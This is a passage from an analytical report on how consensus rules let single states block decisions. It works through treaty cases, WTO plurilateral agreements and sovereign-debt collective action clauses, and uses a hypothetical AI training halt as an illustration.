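| 50% | 24.5 | 34.5 |
| Certain | 5 | 25 |

A fallback vote that members almost never call leaves the blocker with nearly all its leverage. In 2014, for example, India blocked the protocol for the WTO customs agreement. The WTO treaty allowed two-thirds of the members to send the protocol to governments for ratification without India's consent, but they negotiated with India for four months instead.

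### Does an unused vote still discipline blockers?

Diplomats sometimes defend fallback votes by arguing that they work without being used, because a state that knows it would lose prefers to settle. This is hard to check, because the decision is recorded as a consensus whether the threat of a vote worked or the majority gave way. The NPT's extension in 1995 is the best test, because observers counted the votes beforehand.

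The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. With just under 180 parties, 90 votes were enough. The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted a permanent treaty. Many developing countries did not, because periodic renewal was their main way to press the nuclear powers to keep their promise to disarm. Acronym's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) reports that shortly before the extension conference, observers counted a bare majority in favour of indefinite extension.

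The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Rules of Procedure* (1995) made the vote unusually hard to avoid and did not let the conference close without a decision. If members had not reached consensus by Monday 8 May, the president would wait 48 hours, and voting would begin on Wednesday 10 May. States would choose among all the proposals on one written ballot, dropping the least popular after each round until one had a majority.

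Members nearly wrecked this design by arguing over whether the ballot should be secret. Developing countries wanted secrecy to protect them from pressure by the United States, France and others. Western states wanted an open ballot and rejected some delegates' suggestion to put the question to a vote. As a result, the conference adopted its rules only on 10 May, the day voting was supposed to start, although everyone had known about the treaty's majority requirement for 25 years.

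The verbatim record of the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) shows that on 11 May the president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, told the conference that a majority for extension clearly existed, so no vote was needed. Nobody objected, and the sponsors of the rival proposals, including one for renewable 25-year terms, did not pursue them. The decision, reproduced by FAS (1996), extends the treaty "as a majority exists" for doing so. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* calls this a consensus that there was a majority.

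The prospect of a vote clearly mattered. Under a pure consensus rule, Iran or any other opponent could have blocked a permanent treaty. Instead, the doubters bargained over what would accompany it. They obtained a stronger review process and a set of principles on disarmament, and Arab states obtained a resolution on the Middle East. Tanzania said afterwards that it had joined the compromise "with understandable reluctance", which may mean it knew it would have lost a vote.

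But the majority made concessions to reach agreement, because it wanted more than 90 votes. Acronym judges that a bare majority decision without the rest of the package might soon have lost political support. The nuclear powers had also lobbied for months, and some governments traded their support for aid or commercial favours. The voting rule still mattered, because this lobbying aimed to build a majority, and under consensus it would have had to win over every opponent.

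The same conference also had to review how the treaty was working. The rules allowed a vote on that too, by two-thirds after 48 hours, but set no date for it and let the conference close without a result. Members nearly agreed on safeguards and civilian nuclear energy but could not agree on disarmament, so they issued no final declaration. In 1995 blockers had a date for the vote on extension and a fair idea of the count, but they had neither for a vote on the review. This suggests that a vote that is never held restrains blockers only if they expect it to take place. The comparison is imperfect, because the nuclear powers were pushing for the extension but were among those resisting on disarmament.

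## Can willing states go ahead without the blocker?

States that can't call a vote, or don't want to, can still try to go ahead without the blocker. They can take a finished text to a forum that decides by majority, negotiate a treaty elsewhere, or make a smaller agreement inside the same organisation. This works if the willing states can produce the benefit by themselves and states outside the agreement cannot undo it.

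In the earlier example, a blocker could expect 44 for consenting to a decision worth 90 to the others. If the others could make their own agreement, worth 80 to them and nothing to the blocker, the blocker could expect only 4, because they would lose little by leaving it out. If their agreement were worth only 40 to them, the blocker could expect 24. If the blocker also gained 20 from staying outside, perhaps by taking business from states that had accepted new rules, it could expect 34. The general formula for the payment is 44 − (V − g)/2, where V is the value of the separate agreement to the others and g is its value to the blocker.

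### Taking the text to the General Assembly

After India blocked the test-ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, Australia sent the text to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Ebo and Prizeman report that Australia asked the Assembly to resume its session to consider it. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to three (India, Bhutan and Libya), with five abstentions. The Assembly had also adopted the Non-Proliferation Treaty by a vote in 1968.

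The vote settled the text, but the treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states have all ratified it. These states took part in the Conference's 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. At the end of 2023, nine of those ratifications were missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and Russia had just withdrawn its ratification.

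Each of the 44 therefore has a veto much like the one India used in Geneva. The drafters accepted this because the treaty was worth much less to some of the willing states without India, Pakistan and Israel. Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing for good unless those three did too.

The treaty has had some effect anyway. Its signatories built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea announced further nuclear tests.

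The Arms Trade Treaty had an easier path. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, and within days its supporters took the text to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 2 April with 154 votes in favour, 23 abstentions and only the three objectors against. The treaty needed ratification by any 50 states, and it entered into force in December 2014.

The objectors delayed the Arms Trade Treaty by less than a week and gained nothing. But Russia has stayed out, and the United States signed in 2013 and renounced its signature in 2019. The treaty requires governments to refuse sales of arms that they know would be used for atrocities, and an exporter outside it can make the sale instead.

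A transfer to the Assembly also needs a finished text, which supporters of a ban on producing fissile material do not have.

### Treaties negotiated elsewhere

Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines first tried to do so through a UN convention on inhumane weapons, whose members decide by consensus. When its review conference failed to agree on a ban in the mid-1990s, Canada invited willing governments to Ottawa. The final negotiations opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and withdrew from the talks when the others refused. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked the treaty over the exception.

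Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It began in 2007 and produced a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel joined neither treaty.

The landmine treaty's members could still produce much of its benefit on their own. A government that clears its minefields and destroys its stocks protects its own people, whatever other governments do. The treaty is weakest where a member fears a neighbour outside it. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving. All five border Russia, which never joined and has used mines heavily in Ukraine.

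The treaty banning nuclear weapons depends far more on the states that stayed away. Its supporters negotiated it in 2017 at a conference the General Assembly had set up under rules that allowed voting. They adopted it by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. No nuclear-armed state took part, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend.

France complained that the treaty would not lead to the dismantling of any weapons. That is a fair description of its direct effect, since the states that joined had no nuclear weapons to dismantle. Supporters hope the treaty will make the weapons less acceptable over time, which is possible but hard to measure. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that more flexible voting rules could suit humanitarian norms, but that limits on possessing nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them.

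### Why adding to the WTO's rulebook needs everyone

WTO members can sign a treaty among themselves whenever they like, but making it part of WTO law is harder. Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty lists plurilateral agreements, which bind only the members that join them. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), it contains two, on civil aircraft and government procurement. Ministers may add another "exclusively by consensus", so the WTO's fallback vote does not apply.

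The rule is strict because an Annex 4 agreement could disadvantage members that don't sign it. WTO members must normally give every other member the best treatment they give any member, but an Annex 4 agreement may reserve its benefits for those that sign. A plurilateral agreement left out of the rulebook has weaker legal standing, and its parties probably cannot use the WTO's dispute system to enforce it, according to the *MC14 Issue guide* (2026), a policy brief published in Geneva.

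Members need less agreement to change their own schedules, which list each member's maximum tariffs and the services it has opened to foreign firms. A group can agree to write the same improvement into each of its members' schedules. Other members can object if a change would take something away from them, but the whole membership does not have to approve the deal. The Global Solutions Initiative explains that a subset of members can make such an "inclusive" agreement if it creates no new barriers and extends the benefits to everyone.

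The drawback of going ahead without the blocker is that outsiders benefit without giving anything in return. In 1996 a group of WTO members agreed to remove tariffs on information technology products, but only once the participants accounted for about 90% of world trade in them. With a smaller group, too much of the gain would have gone to exporters in countries that kept their own tariffs.

Third World Network argues that the technology agreement is no precedent for adding new regulatory rules through schedules, because it only cut tariffs on specific products. When about 70 members used their schedules to adopt rules on licensing service suppliers, India and South Africa objected to some of the changes before the rules took effect in 2024. Schedules would be even less suitable for an agreement on investment in mines and factories, since they cover only goods and services.

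### India alone against the investment agreement

The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement would make procedures for foreign investors simpler and more transparent and would provide help for poorer countries, according to Jose's *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement*. It leaves out the most contentious subjects, such as investors' right to sue governments. *Investment Facilitation for Development at WTO*, a paper from an Indian think tank, objects that the agreement's procedural rules would still turn domestic regulation into binding international commitments.

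India, South Africa and Türkiye all opposed adding the agreement to Annex 4. *Are We One Step Away from a Ministerial Decision* (Comont, 2026) reports that South Africa dropped its objection in December 2025 and Türkiye on 26 March 2026, the opening day of the Yaoundé conference. Two days later, ministers considered a request from 128 members, and only India refused it. Kanth reports that Cameroon, the host, and Mozambique, speaking for the African Group, pleaded with India to let it pass.

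Part of India's legal argument is that investment is too loosely connected to trade to fall within the WTO's mandate. Comont replies that existing WTO agreements already cover some investment measures. Members also had investment on their negotiating agenda from 2001 to 2004, and they removed it for reasons other than doubt about the WTO's authority. This is a good answer, though the earlier negotiation does not oblige India to accept a new one.

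India also objects that the full membership never approved the talks. Comont says most members now accept that a group may propose an agreement on its own initiative, provided that everyone consents to adding it. But India can still withhold its consent. Because the treaty gives it the right to refuse, India's critics can only argue that it is using that power unwisely.

India's complaint about money is stronger than it looks. The agreement's supporters say that WTO staff routinely help large groups of members negotiate, but Comont points out that the larger cost would come later, from the agreement's permanent committee. He suggests that the participants should pay for it. He suspects that India's main worry is precedent, since one investment agreement could lead to others on subjects that India wants to keep out of the WTO.

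At Yaoundé, India's commerce minister said that members should first agree on safeguards for plurilateral agreements in general. India proposed some in September, after a summit of the BRICS countries, which include China, the investment agreement's leading supporter. According to The Indian Express' *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026), India wants safeguards that protect the rights of members who stay out of an agreement and keep such agreements from straining the WTO's budget. These demands bear directly on the investment agreement, so this is open linkage. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) leaves open whether India is softening.

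India may also have more support than it appeared to have in Yaoundé. In October 2026 the African, Caribbean and Pacific group told members that plurilateral agreements must concern issues within the WTO's mandate, which is India's argument. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that 40 of the group's members have nevertheless joined the investment agreement, and attributes the inconsistency to muddled thinking. Some of those governments may instead support the agreement but not want it to set a precedent.

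By then the agreement had 131 participants, and members had blocked it 12 times. The participants do not need India's consent to simplify their own procedures, so they could put the agreement into effect among themselves. The agreement would then be outside the WTO's rulebook, and the participants evidently value having it there enough to keep asking for its inclusion.

### The e-commerce group goes ahead

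Members that had negotiated a separate agreement on e-commerce decided to go ahead without consensus. They had asked the General Council to add the agreement to Annex 4 in February and December 2025 and failed both times. On 28 March 2026, the day India blocked the investment agreement, 66 members announced "interim arrangements" for applying the e-commerce agreement among themselves. According to the Greek news site Insider.gr, a senior European diplomat told Reuters that this sent India a message that the others would go ahead if it used consensus to block them.

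The agreement's participants account for about 70% of global trade, according to a joint statement published by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT (2026). But that figure includes their trade with non-members, and Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* notes that the United States, Brazil and India have not joined. The agreement bans customs duties on digital transmissions between its members, partly replacing the WTO-wide moratorium that lapsed the same month. It also has its own appeals procedure.

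The agreement will enter into force 30 days after 45 members have accepted it, and the organisers are aiming for mid-2027. Governments are still completing their domestic procedures. Switzerland's public consultation, for example, runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler 2026, *WTO*).

The participants chose the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, as the agreement's depositary, who keeps the official text, receives each government's acceptance and notifies the others. On 10 June she sent members a certified copy, a clerical act that started a dispute about whether a group can use the WTO's staff for an agreement the WTO has not adopted.

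*The unravelling of the WTO's institutional sanctity* (Mohamadieh, 2026) argues from the wording of the WTO treaty that the director-general, Okonjo-Iweala, exceeded her mandate by accepting the role of depositary for the e-commerce agreement. Article XIV makes the director-general depositary for the WTO's own agreements, including plurilateral ones, but Article II:3 defines plurilateral agreements as those in Annex 4, which doesn't include the e-commerce agreement. The WTO's staff replied that nothing in the treaty prevents her from acting as depositary for other agreements, and that customary law and UN practice support it (Kanth, 2026, *WTO*).

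The underlying disagreement is about what the treaty's silence means. Mohamadieh is right if officials may do only what members have authorised, and the director-general is right if they may do whatever members have not forbidden. The second reading seems reasonable for keeping documents, but it is harder to defend for the staff work that the agreement also assigns to the WTO, because members outside the agreement would help pay for it.

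Pakistan told the General Council in July that it objected to this use of the institution but had no problem with the agreement's content, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Trade β Blog reports that in October the United States said the director-general had no authority to accept the role, and the European Union disagreed. The New Zealand legal scholar Jane Kelsey fears that if groups can get the WTO's services this way, they will have no reason to seek consensus under Annex 4.

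The objectors could make the agreement less convenient, but they probably could not stop it, since one or more of the participating states could act as depositary, as Mohamadieh herself notes. An outsider might do more damage by complaining that participants were giving each other better treatment than WTO rules allow. But the losing side could then block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

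The United States tried the same approach with the lapsed moratorium. In May 2026 Türkiye withdrew its objection to a four-year extension, but Brazil did not. The United States and 18 other members then promised not to charge duties on electronic transmissions, according to The Nation Thailand's *WTO members agree e-commerce duty pact after moratorium lapses*. The head of the International Chamber of Commerce welcomed the pact as a temporary fix. The governments most likely to charge duties did not sign it, so it gives exporters certainty in markets where they already faced little risk.

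### Appeals without the blocked court

The interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes has a firmer legal basis than the e-commerce agreement. Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules lets any two members agree to send a dispute to arbitration without the other members' approval. In 2020 the European Union, China and others used it to replace the blocked Appellate Body among themselves. They promised in advance to take any appeal against a panel's ruling in a dispute between them to arbitrators, and to accept the result.

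Three arbitrators, chosen from a pool of ten, hear each appeal and aim to finish within 90 days. By March 2026, arbitrators had decided two appeals, one between the European Union and Colombia over duties on frozen chips and one between the European Union and China over patent lawsuits. The United States objected in 2020 to the WTO paying for support staff, much as it later objected to the director-general's role in the e-commerce agreement, but it could not stop other members from using the appeal arrangement.

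The arrangement works because a dispute has only two sides, and if both have joined, they can have a binding appeal without anyone else. The arrangement cannot bind the United States, which has not joined.

### Why a halt is harder than a customs reform

Customs reform is close to the ideal case for going ahead without a blocker. A country that speeds up its ports saves its own traders money even if a neighbour keeps its forms and queues.

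Judging by these cases, an AI halt would be much harder to achieve without the blocker. Its main benefit would be that nobody trained a model above the agreed level. If the danger from such models could spread across borders, one outsider that kept training would expose the participants too, and they would have gained little by giving up their own models.

The outsider might even gain from the halt, since researchers, investors and customers could move there. Suppose a partial halt were worth 10 to the participants and 20 to the blocker. By the formula above, the blocker could expect 49 for joining, more than the 44 it could expect if the others had no alternative. The participants would also have a growing reason to leave, as Russia's neighbours had with the landmine treaty.

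Whether willing states can go ahead depends largely on which state stays out. If it has neither the chips nor the data centres to train large models, its absence would barely weaken a halt, and it could ask for little in return for joining. If the United States or China stayed out, some of the most capable developers would be free to continue. A partial halt could still reduce the danger, because fewer developers would be taking the risk. The participants could also refuse to sell chips to the states outside, which would make it harder for those states to undo the halt and less profitable to stay out. That would work only if the participants controlled most of the chip supply.

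## What does sovereign debt show about overcoming holdouts?

Governments that sell bonds also face holdouts who gain from other people's agreement. When a state cannot repay, most creditors may accept less, but a creditor who refuses can end up with more than those who agreed. Since 2003, governments and investors have reduced this problem by writing a majority vote into the bonds.

### Why a creditor refuses

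No bankruptcy court can cut a state's debts, so a government that runs short of money has to ask its creditors to exchange their bonds for new ones that pay less or pay later.

Suppose a state owes $10 billion and can afford to repay $4 billion. It offers 35 cents on the dollar, which would cost $3.5 billion if everyone accepted. The spare $500 million would let it repay up to about $770 million of the bonds in full instead. A fund with $50 million of bonds may therefore refuse the offer, hoping to be paid in full. But if too many creditors refuse, the exchange fails.

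Older bonds under New York law made it easy to hold out, because changing the payment terms required every holder's consent. English law had allowed changes by majority vote since 1879. *The Argentine collective action clause controversy* (Buchheit and Gulati, 2020) quotes Francis Beaufort Palmer, the lawyer who claimed to have invented these votes, who wanted to protect the majority from "the stupidity, fraud, or greed of an insignificant minority". The US Congress banned such votes in publicly sold corporate bonds in 1939, because it wanted a bankruptcy judge to supervise any reduction of the debt. Foreign states cannot use American bankruptcy law, so that reason never applied to them, but American lawyers came to think of the votes as improper anyway.

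The unanimity rule gave a bondholder less power than a consensus rule gives a state. A bondholder could only keep its old bond and sue for full payment; it could not stop others from exchanging theirs.

### Argentina's holdouts

Argentina defaulted in 2001. *Argentina's Debt Saga 2001-2016* (Makoff, 2024) reports that creditors with 76% of the debt had settled after the country's 2005 exchange, and 92% after it reopened the offer in 2010. Fortune (2016) reports that the two exchanges paid roughly 30 cents on the dollar. Elliott Management, a New York hedge fund, led the creditors who refused.

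The holdouts won court judgments for the full value of their bonds but spent years failing to seize Argentine assets. In October 2010 Elliott argued instead that Argentina was breaking the old bonds' *pari passu*, or equal-treatment, clause by paying the creditors who had settled and not the holdouts. In February 2012 a New York judge, Thomas Griesa, agreed. He barred Argentina from paying the settled creditors without making corresponding payments to the holdouts, and a higher court upheld his ruling, according to Jones Day's *Sovereign Debt Update*. The order took effect in June 2014. Argentina still refused to pay the holdouts, so it could not pay the majority who had settled either, and it defaulted again.

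The ruling gave a small minority of creditors something close to a veto. Before it, a holdout's refusal did little harm to the creditors who had settled. Now the holdouts could stop payments to those creditors, much as France's threat to block the Libya resolution put the Lockerbie families' money at risk.

Mauricio Macri won the presidency in November 2015 and wanted Argentina to borrow abroad again. In early 2016 the main holdout funds agreed to take 75% of their full judgments, including interest, plus a payment for other claims and some legal costs (BNamericas, *Argentina and holdout funds reach agreement*). Griesa said he would lift his order once Argentina had repealed several laws and paid everyone who had settled by 29 February (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Sovereign Debt Litigation*, 2016). Argentina raised $16.5 billion from new bonds and paid the funds $9.3 billion on 22 April (Taipei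 Times, 2016). Griesa lifted the order the same day.

The 75% and the 30 cents are not directly comparable, because the judgments included years of unpaid interest. If interest had doubled a claim of 100 to 200, a holdout would have received 150, five times what the exchanges paid. The real advantage was smaller, because holdouts waited 11 years after the first exchange and had to pay lawyers, while creditors who settled received interest until 2014. But it was large enough to reward a fund that could wait. The dispute took almost 15 years, according to Guzman's *An Analysis of Argentina's 2001 Default Resolution*, and few ordinary savers could have held out that long.

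### A majority vote in the contract

Mexico issued a New York law bond with a collective action clause in February 2003. Such a clause lets a set majority of creditors bind all of them to new payment terms. In the model that Mexico followed, the majority was 75% of the outstanding principal of that bond series. (A series is a batch of identical bonds, and a government may have dozens.)

But each series voted separately, so a fund could block the change in a small series by buying a quarter of it. Three months later, Uruguay pooled votes across series for the first time. Its clause required approval from holders of 85% of the principal across all the series and two-thirds within each. This was only a slight improvement, because a fund could still block a series by buying just over a third of it instead of a quarter.

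In August 2014 the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body, published a model clause with stronger pooling. Its press release, ICMA (2014), cited the possible fallout from Argentina's default. According to ICMA's *Standard Aggregated Collective Action Clauses* (2015), a government can choose between three methods:

- a vote within one series, which needs 75% of its principal
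- a two-part vote, which needs two-thirds of the principal across all the series and more than half in each
- a single vote across all the series, which needs 75% of their combined principal and the same offer to every holder

ICMA also published a new equal-treatment clause stating that the borrower has no duty to pay creditors equally, as Clifford Chance's *New ICMA sovereign collective action and pari passu clauses* (2014) notes. This ruled out the argument Elliott had used.

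These percentages are shares of all outstanding bonds, not just those voted. A creditor who doesn't vote therefore counts against the proposal, unlike a state that stays silent under a consensus rule.

### What a blocking stake costs

Suppose the state that owes $10 billion has one small series of $200 million, and its bonds trade at 30 cents on the dollar.

| Voting rule | Smallest stake that blocks | Cost at 30 cents | What it blocks |
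|---|---|---|---|
| Every holder must agree | One bond | Almost nothing | New terms for that series |
| 75% within each series | Just over $50 million | $15 million | New terms for that series |
| Two-thirds overall and more than half in each | $100 million | $30 million | The whole offer, unless the state may drop the series |
| Single 75% vote | Just over $2.5 billion | $750 million | The whole offer |

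Blocking the single vote costs 50 times as much as blocking a 75% vote within the small series. ICMA's *Sovereign Bond Consultation Paper June Supplement* (2014) gives this higher cost as a reason for pooling votes, since it should discourage dissenters from buying blocking stakes.

A single vote also reduces what a blocker can gain. The state could pay a $50 million holdout in full but not a $2.5 billion one, because it can afford only about $770 million in such payments. The large holder could still demand a better offer, but everyone would have to get the same one. If it got the offer raised from 35 to 40 cents on the dollar, it would earn an extra $125 million, but not at the other creditors' expense, since they would share an extra $375 million.

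The two-part vote protects less against holdouts, but it lets a government offer different terms to different series. That can matter when one bond is due next month and another in 20 years. Galli and Guibaud (2024), in *The Aggregation Dilemma*, model this choice and find that the best method depends on how much bondholders differ within and between series, and on the size of the series.

### Greece in 2012

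Greece restructured about €200 billion of bonds in March and April 2012. More than 86% of the debt was under Greek law and had no clause letting a majority of holders bind the rest. Parliament added one after the bonds were issued, through a law of 23 February (Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati, 2013, *The Greek Debt Restructuring*). It let holders of two-thirds of the principal voting bind all other holders, provided that holders of at least half the principal took part. Holders of all the Greek-law government bonds voted as one pool. Holders of 82.5% accepted, and the law bound everyone else.

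Greece could not rewrite its foreign-law bonds in the same way. Those under English law had majority clauses, but each series voted separately, and funds had bought blocking stakes. Buchheit and Gulati count 19 of 36 series as staying out. Zettelmeyer and colleagues count 16 foreign-law bonds whose holders rejected the change, one that lacked a quorum and seven on which Greece attempted no vote.

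The holdouts from Greece's debt exchange kept €6.4 billion of bonds, 3.1% of the eligible debt. By July 2013, Greece had repaid in full every one of these bonds that had fallen due. The first payment, €435 million in May 2012, reportedly went almost entirely to Dart Management, a fund that had also held out against Brazil and Argentina. Creditors who accepted the exchange had received securities worth about 23 cents per euro of principal. Repaying the holdouts may have spared Greece a court battle, but it also showed investors that they could get more by refusing an exchange. Zettelmeyer and colleagues warn that such generous treatment of holdouts will make later European restructurings harder.

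The Greek result doesn't show the effect of the retrofitted clause alone. Many of the bonds belonged to banks and insurers that their own governments could pressure, and the offer included short-term, near-cash notes worth 15% of the old principal. The clause mattered most for the other creditors, who held at least 40% of the debt.

### Argentina tests the 2014 model

In 2020 Argentina and Ecuador became the first governments to use the pooled votes in ICMA's model clause. Argentina used the two-part vote for 17 series of bonds it had sold since 2016. Under the New York version of the clause, a government had to name the series in the pool at the start, and if support in any one of them fell short of half, the whole offer failed.

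Argentina asked its creditors to let it drop a bond series from the pool after counting the votes. Critics compared this to throwing out ballots after an election. Argentina also disclosed that it might later make a second offer to any series left out, a tactic bankers nicknamed "Pac-Man".

Buchheit and Gulati show how the two steps could defeat a minority large enough to block a single vote. Suppose holders of 70% of the debt accept the first offer, which is enough for a two-part vote but not for a single vote. One series with 8% of the debt refuses, and the government leaves it out of the exchange. Holders of the other 92%, including those who voted no, now have new bonds. The government then offers everyone a slightly higher interest rate in a single vote. The 92% gladly accept, and their votes bind the last 8%.

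Ecuador, which was restructuring at the same time, proposed limits on both tactics. It could change the pool only if creditors had five business days to withdraw their votes, or if holders of more than two-thirds of the original pool had approved the deal. It would have to wait three years to make a second offer unless more than 75% had accepted the first. IFR's *Americas Restructuring* reports that Argentina also agreed to put protections against both tactics in its new bonds.

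Holders of 93.4% of the eligible Argentine debt accepted the 2020 restructuring offer, and collective action clauses raised the total to about 99%, according to *Argentina in $63.4 Billion Debt Restructuring* (2020), an announcement by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Argentina. In 2005, without such clauses, holders of 76% accepted. The two offers also differed in other ways, so the clauses do not explain the whole increase. But some of the 93.4% may have accepted because of the clauses, since a creditor who expects to be bound by the majority's decision has little reason to refuse.

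### The record since 2024

Ukraine restructured more than $20 billion of bonds in August 2024, with holders of over 97% accepting (Bloomberg's *Ukraine's Bondholders Approve $20 Billion Debt Restructuring* (2024)). The deal required consent from holders of two-thirds of the bonds overall and half of each series, and support was at least 95% in every series (UNN's *Ukraine's creditors approve $20 billion debt restructuring*). The creditors gave up 37% of their principal. In December 2025, holders of 99% of a separate security linked to Ukraine's economic growth agreed to exchange it, and only 75% was required (The Financial Express' *Ukraine clinches deal to restructure $2.6 billion in toxic GDP warrants*).

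Eight countries restructured debts to private creditors, or began to, between 2020 and 2025. The IMF's *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025) finds very high participation in the bond deals and only one case of a holdout. Its assessment of loans from banks and other lenders is less positive. Majority voting could help there but is not widely used. The contrast suggests that majority-voting clauses in bonds make a difference, though loans also differ from bonds in other ways. For example, they are more often secured by collateral.

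### Do the clauses make borrowing dearer?

A clause that lets a majority of bondholders rewrite a bond's terms could lead investors to demand higher interest, because it makes it easier for a government to pay less, or to accept lower interest, because it makes a long fight with holdouts less likely. Carletti, Colla and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Law*, found that euro-area bonds with such clauses traded at lower yields than those without. Chung and Papaioannou (2021), in *Enhanced Collective Action Clauses and Sovereign Borrowing Costs*, linked the 2014 model of the clause to lower borrowing costs between September 2014 and February 2020.

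The evidence gives little support to the fear that creditors would charge much more to lend if they gave up their individual vetoes. But not every study agrees, and no government used the 2014 clauses in those years, so investors were pricing a rule they had never seen in action.

### Protecting the minority

A majority that can bind all bondholders can also abuse that power. Buchheit and Gulati imagine a government with ten series of bonds that treats the holders of nine generously and makes the holders of the tenth write off 90% of their principal. In a pooled vote with no safeguards, holders of the nine would outvote holders of the tenth.

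The single vote prevents this by requiring the government to offer every holder the same terms, or the same menu of choices, with equal payment per dollar of principal. In the two-part vote, the holders of each series can protect themselves by rejecting the offer. ICMA's model also excludes from the vote any bonds the debtor controls, including those held by its central bank or state-owned companies, so a government cannot buy up its own debt and vote for a reduction. An agent independent of the government counts the votes. The government must also tell creditors how it plans to treat the bonds left out of the pool.

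Offering all creditors the same terms can still hurt some much more than others. Greece offered every private bondholder the same package, but those whose bonds were about to mature lost 75% or more of their bonds' value, while those with bonds due after 2025 lost less than half. Greece also exempted more than €56 billion of bonds held by the European Central Bank and other public institutions by swapping them into a separate series just before the offer. The rule against the debtor voting does not cover a private bank that votes yes because its regulator wants it to.

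### What treaties can borrow

The most useful lesson is that majority voting is much easier to agree on before a dispute begins than during one. Investors who buy a bond with a majority clause agree to accept later decisions before they know whether they will be in the minority. States can do the same when they ratify a treaty, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let a majority decide on its extension. Greece was able to add majority voting during its debt crisis only because its parliament controlled the law governing the bonds, and no parliament has that power over treaties between states.

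Pooling votes could also help. Under a majority rule, a package like Switzerland's for the OSCE chair would be harder to block, because a state objecting to one item would need enough allies to defeat the whole package. But the pool must be fixed before anyone votes. Otherwise, the chair could use Argentina's tactic and drop items after seeing the count.

The protections for minorities are harder to copy. Bondholders want money, so a lawyer can check whether each has received the same amount per dollar owed. States care about security, trade and prestige, and identical terms may hurt one far more than another. Votes are also harder to weight. A creditor's vote depends on how much it is owed, but states would have to argue over whether to count population, wealth or one vote each.

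Bond clauses also work because courts enforce them. A creditor who loses the vote can no longer sue in New York or London for the old payments. An outvoted state, however, can ignore the decision or leave the treaty, and other states may be unable to do much about it.

An outvoted creditor doesn't have to do anything for new bond terms to take effect, because the debtor just pays less. But a treaty decision that imposes a duty needs the outvoted state to act. Lifting a common restriction, such as an AI halt, is closer to the bond case, because the majority can resume what it was doing without the objector's help.

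## Does consensus protect small states or conceal the power of large ones?

Under a consensus rule every state has the same weight, unlike in a bond vote, where a creditor's weight depends on how much it is owed. Samoa can stop a WTO decision just as the United States can. Many governments of small and poor countries see this power as their best protection. Critics reply that the right to object does little for a state that cannot bear the consequences of using it.

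### One state, one objection

Samoa defended consensus at the WTO's General Council in May 2024, on behalf of the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) group and the African Group. According to Van den Bossche, their paper argued that consensus shields "especially the smallest, poorest and most vulnerable" members from shifts in power. He contrasts the WTO with the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where quotas give some members more weight than others. The African Group repeated the point before the Yaoundé conference, calling consensus a "cornerstone" of the WTO's legitimacy, according to Third World Network.

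The defenders also argue that a majority should not be able to impose a rule on the members who would bear its costs. A new patent rule might cost nothing to a hundred governments that already follow it and a great deal to one that would have to set up a patent office. At Yaoundé, India's commerce minister spoke of each member's sovereign right not to bind itself to rules it does not accept, according to India Shipping News' *Consensus-based decision-making is the bedrock of WTO's legitimacy*.

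But small states do not all agree. The proposal for "responsible" consensus that the ACP group rejected in 2024 came from nine members, including Brunei, Costa Rica, Singapore and The Gambia, one of the world's poorest countries. India said it came from members "enjoying dominance in terms of power dynamics", but Van den Bossche points out that none of the nine fits that description. Small economies that depend on trade may want new rules more than they fear them.

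Large states also value their veto. According to Kanth, the United States told the same meeting that members could block decisions that conflict with their vital interests. So the consensus rule cannot be explained only as a concession by large states to small ones.

### What an objection costs

*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002), a study of the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), is the best-known statement of the opposing case. In what Steinberg calls law-based bargaining, states rely on their equal rights under the rules, so any state can refuse a deal that would hurt it, and all of them gain by roughly similar amounts. In power-based bargaining, states use pressure from outside the rules, and the results can be lopsided or even leave some states worse off.

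Steinberg finds that governments have opened trade rounds through law-based bargaining and closed them through power-based bargaining. The difference matters because opening a round mostly commits governments to talk, while the binding obligations come at the end.

Market size is the obvious source of pressure, since a large economy can shut out a small country's exports at little cost to itself. In the earlier example, a blocker could expect 44 for consenting to a decision worth 90 to the others and 2 to itself. Suppose the others can also withdraw trade preferences worth 100 to the blocker, at a cost to themselves of only 2. The blocker keeps its formal right to object, but the payment falls to minus 5. It gives up 5 to get a decision worth 2, and ends up 3 worse off than if nobody had proposed anything.

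Diplomats describe pressure of this kind in *Power Politics in the WTO* (Kwa 2003), which draws on almost 30 interviews held after the 2001 Doha ministerial conference. One recalled how the United States first obtained the moratorium on digital duties in 1998. It proposed the moratorium at the last moment, and most developing countries opposed it. They gave way one by one, with Mexico and Pakistan the last to do so.

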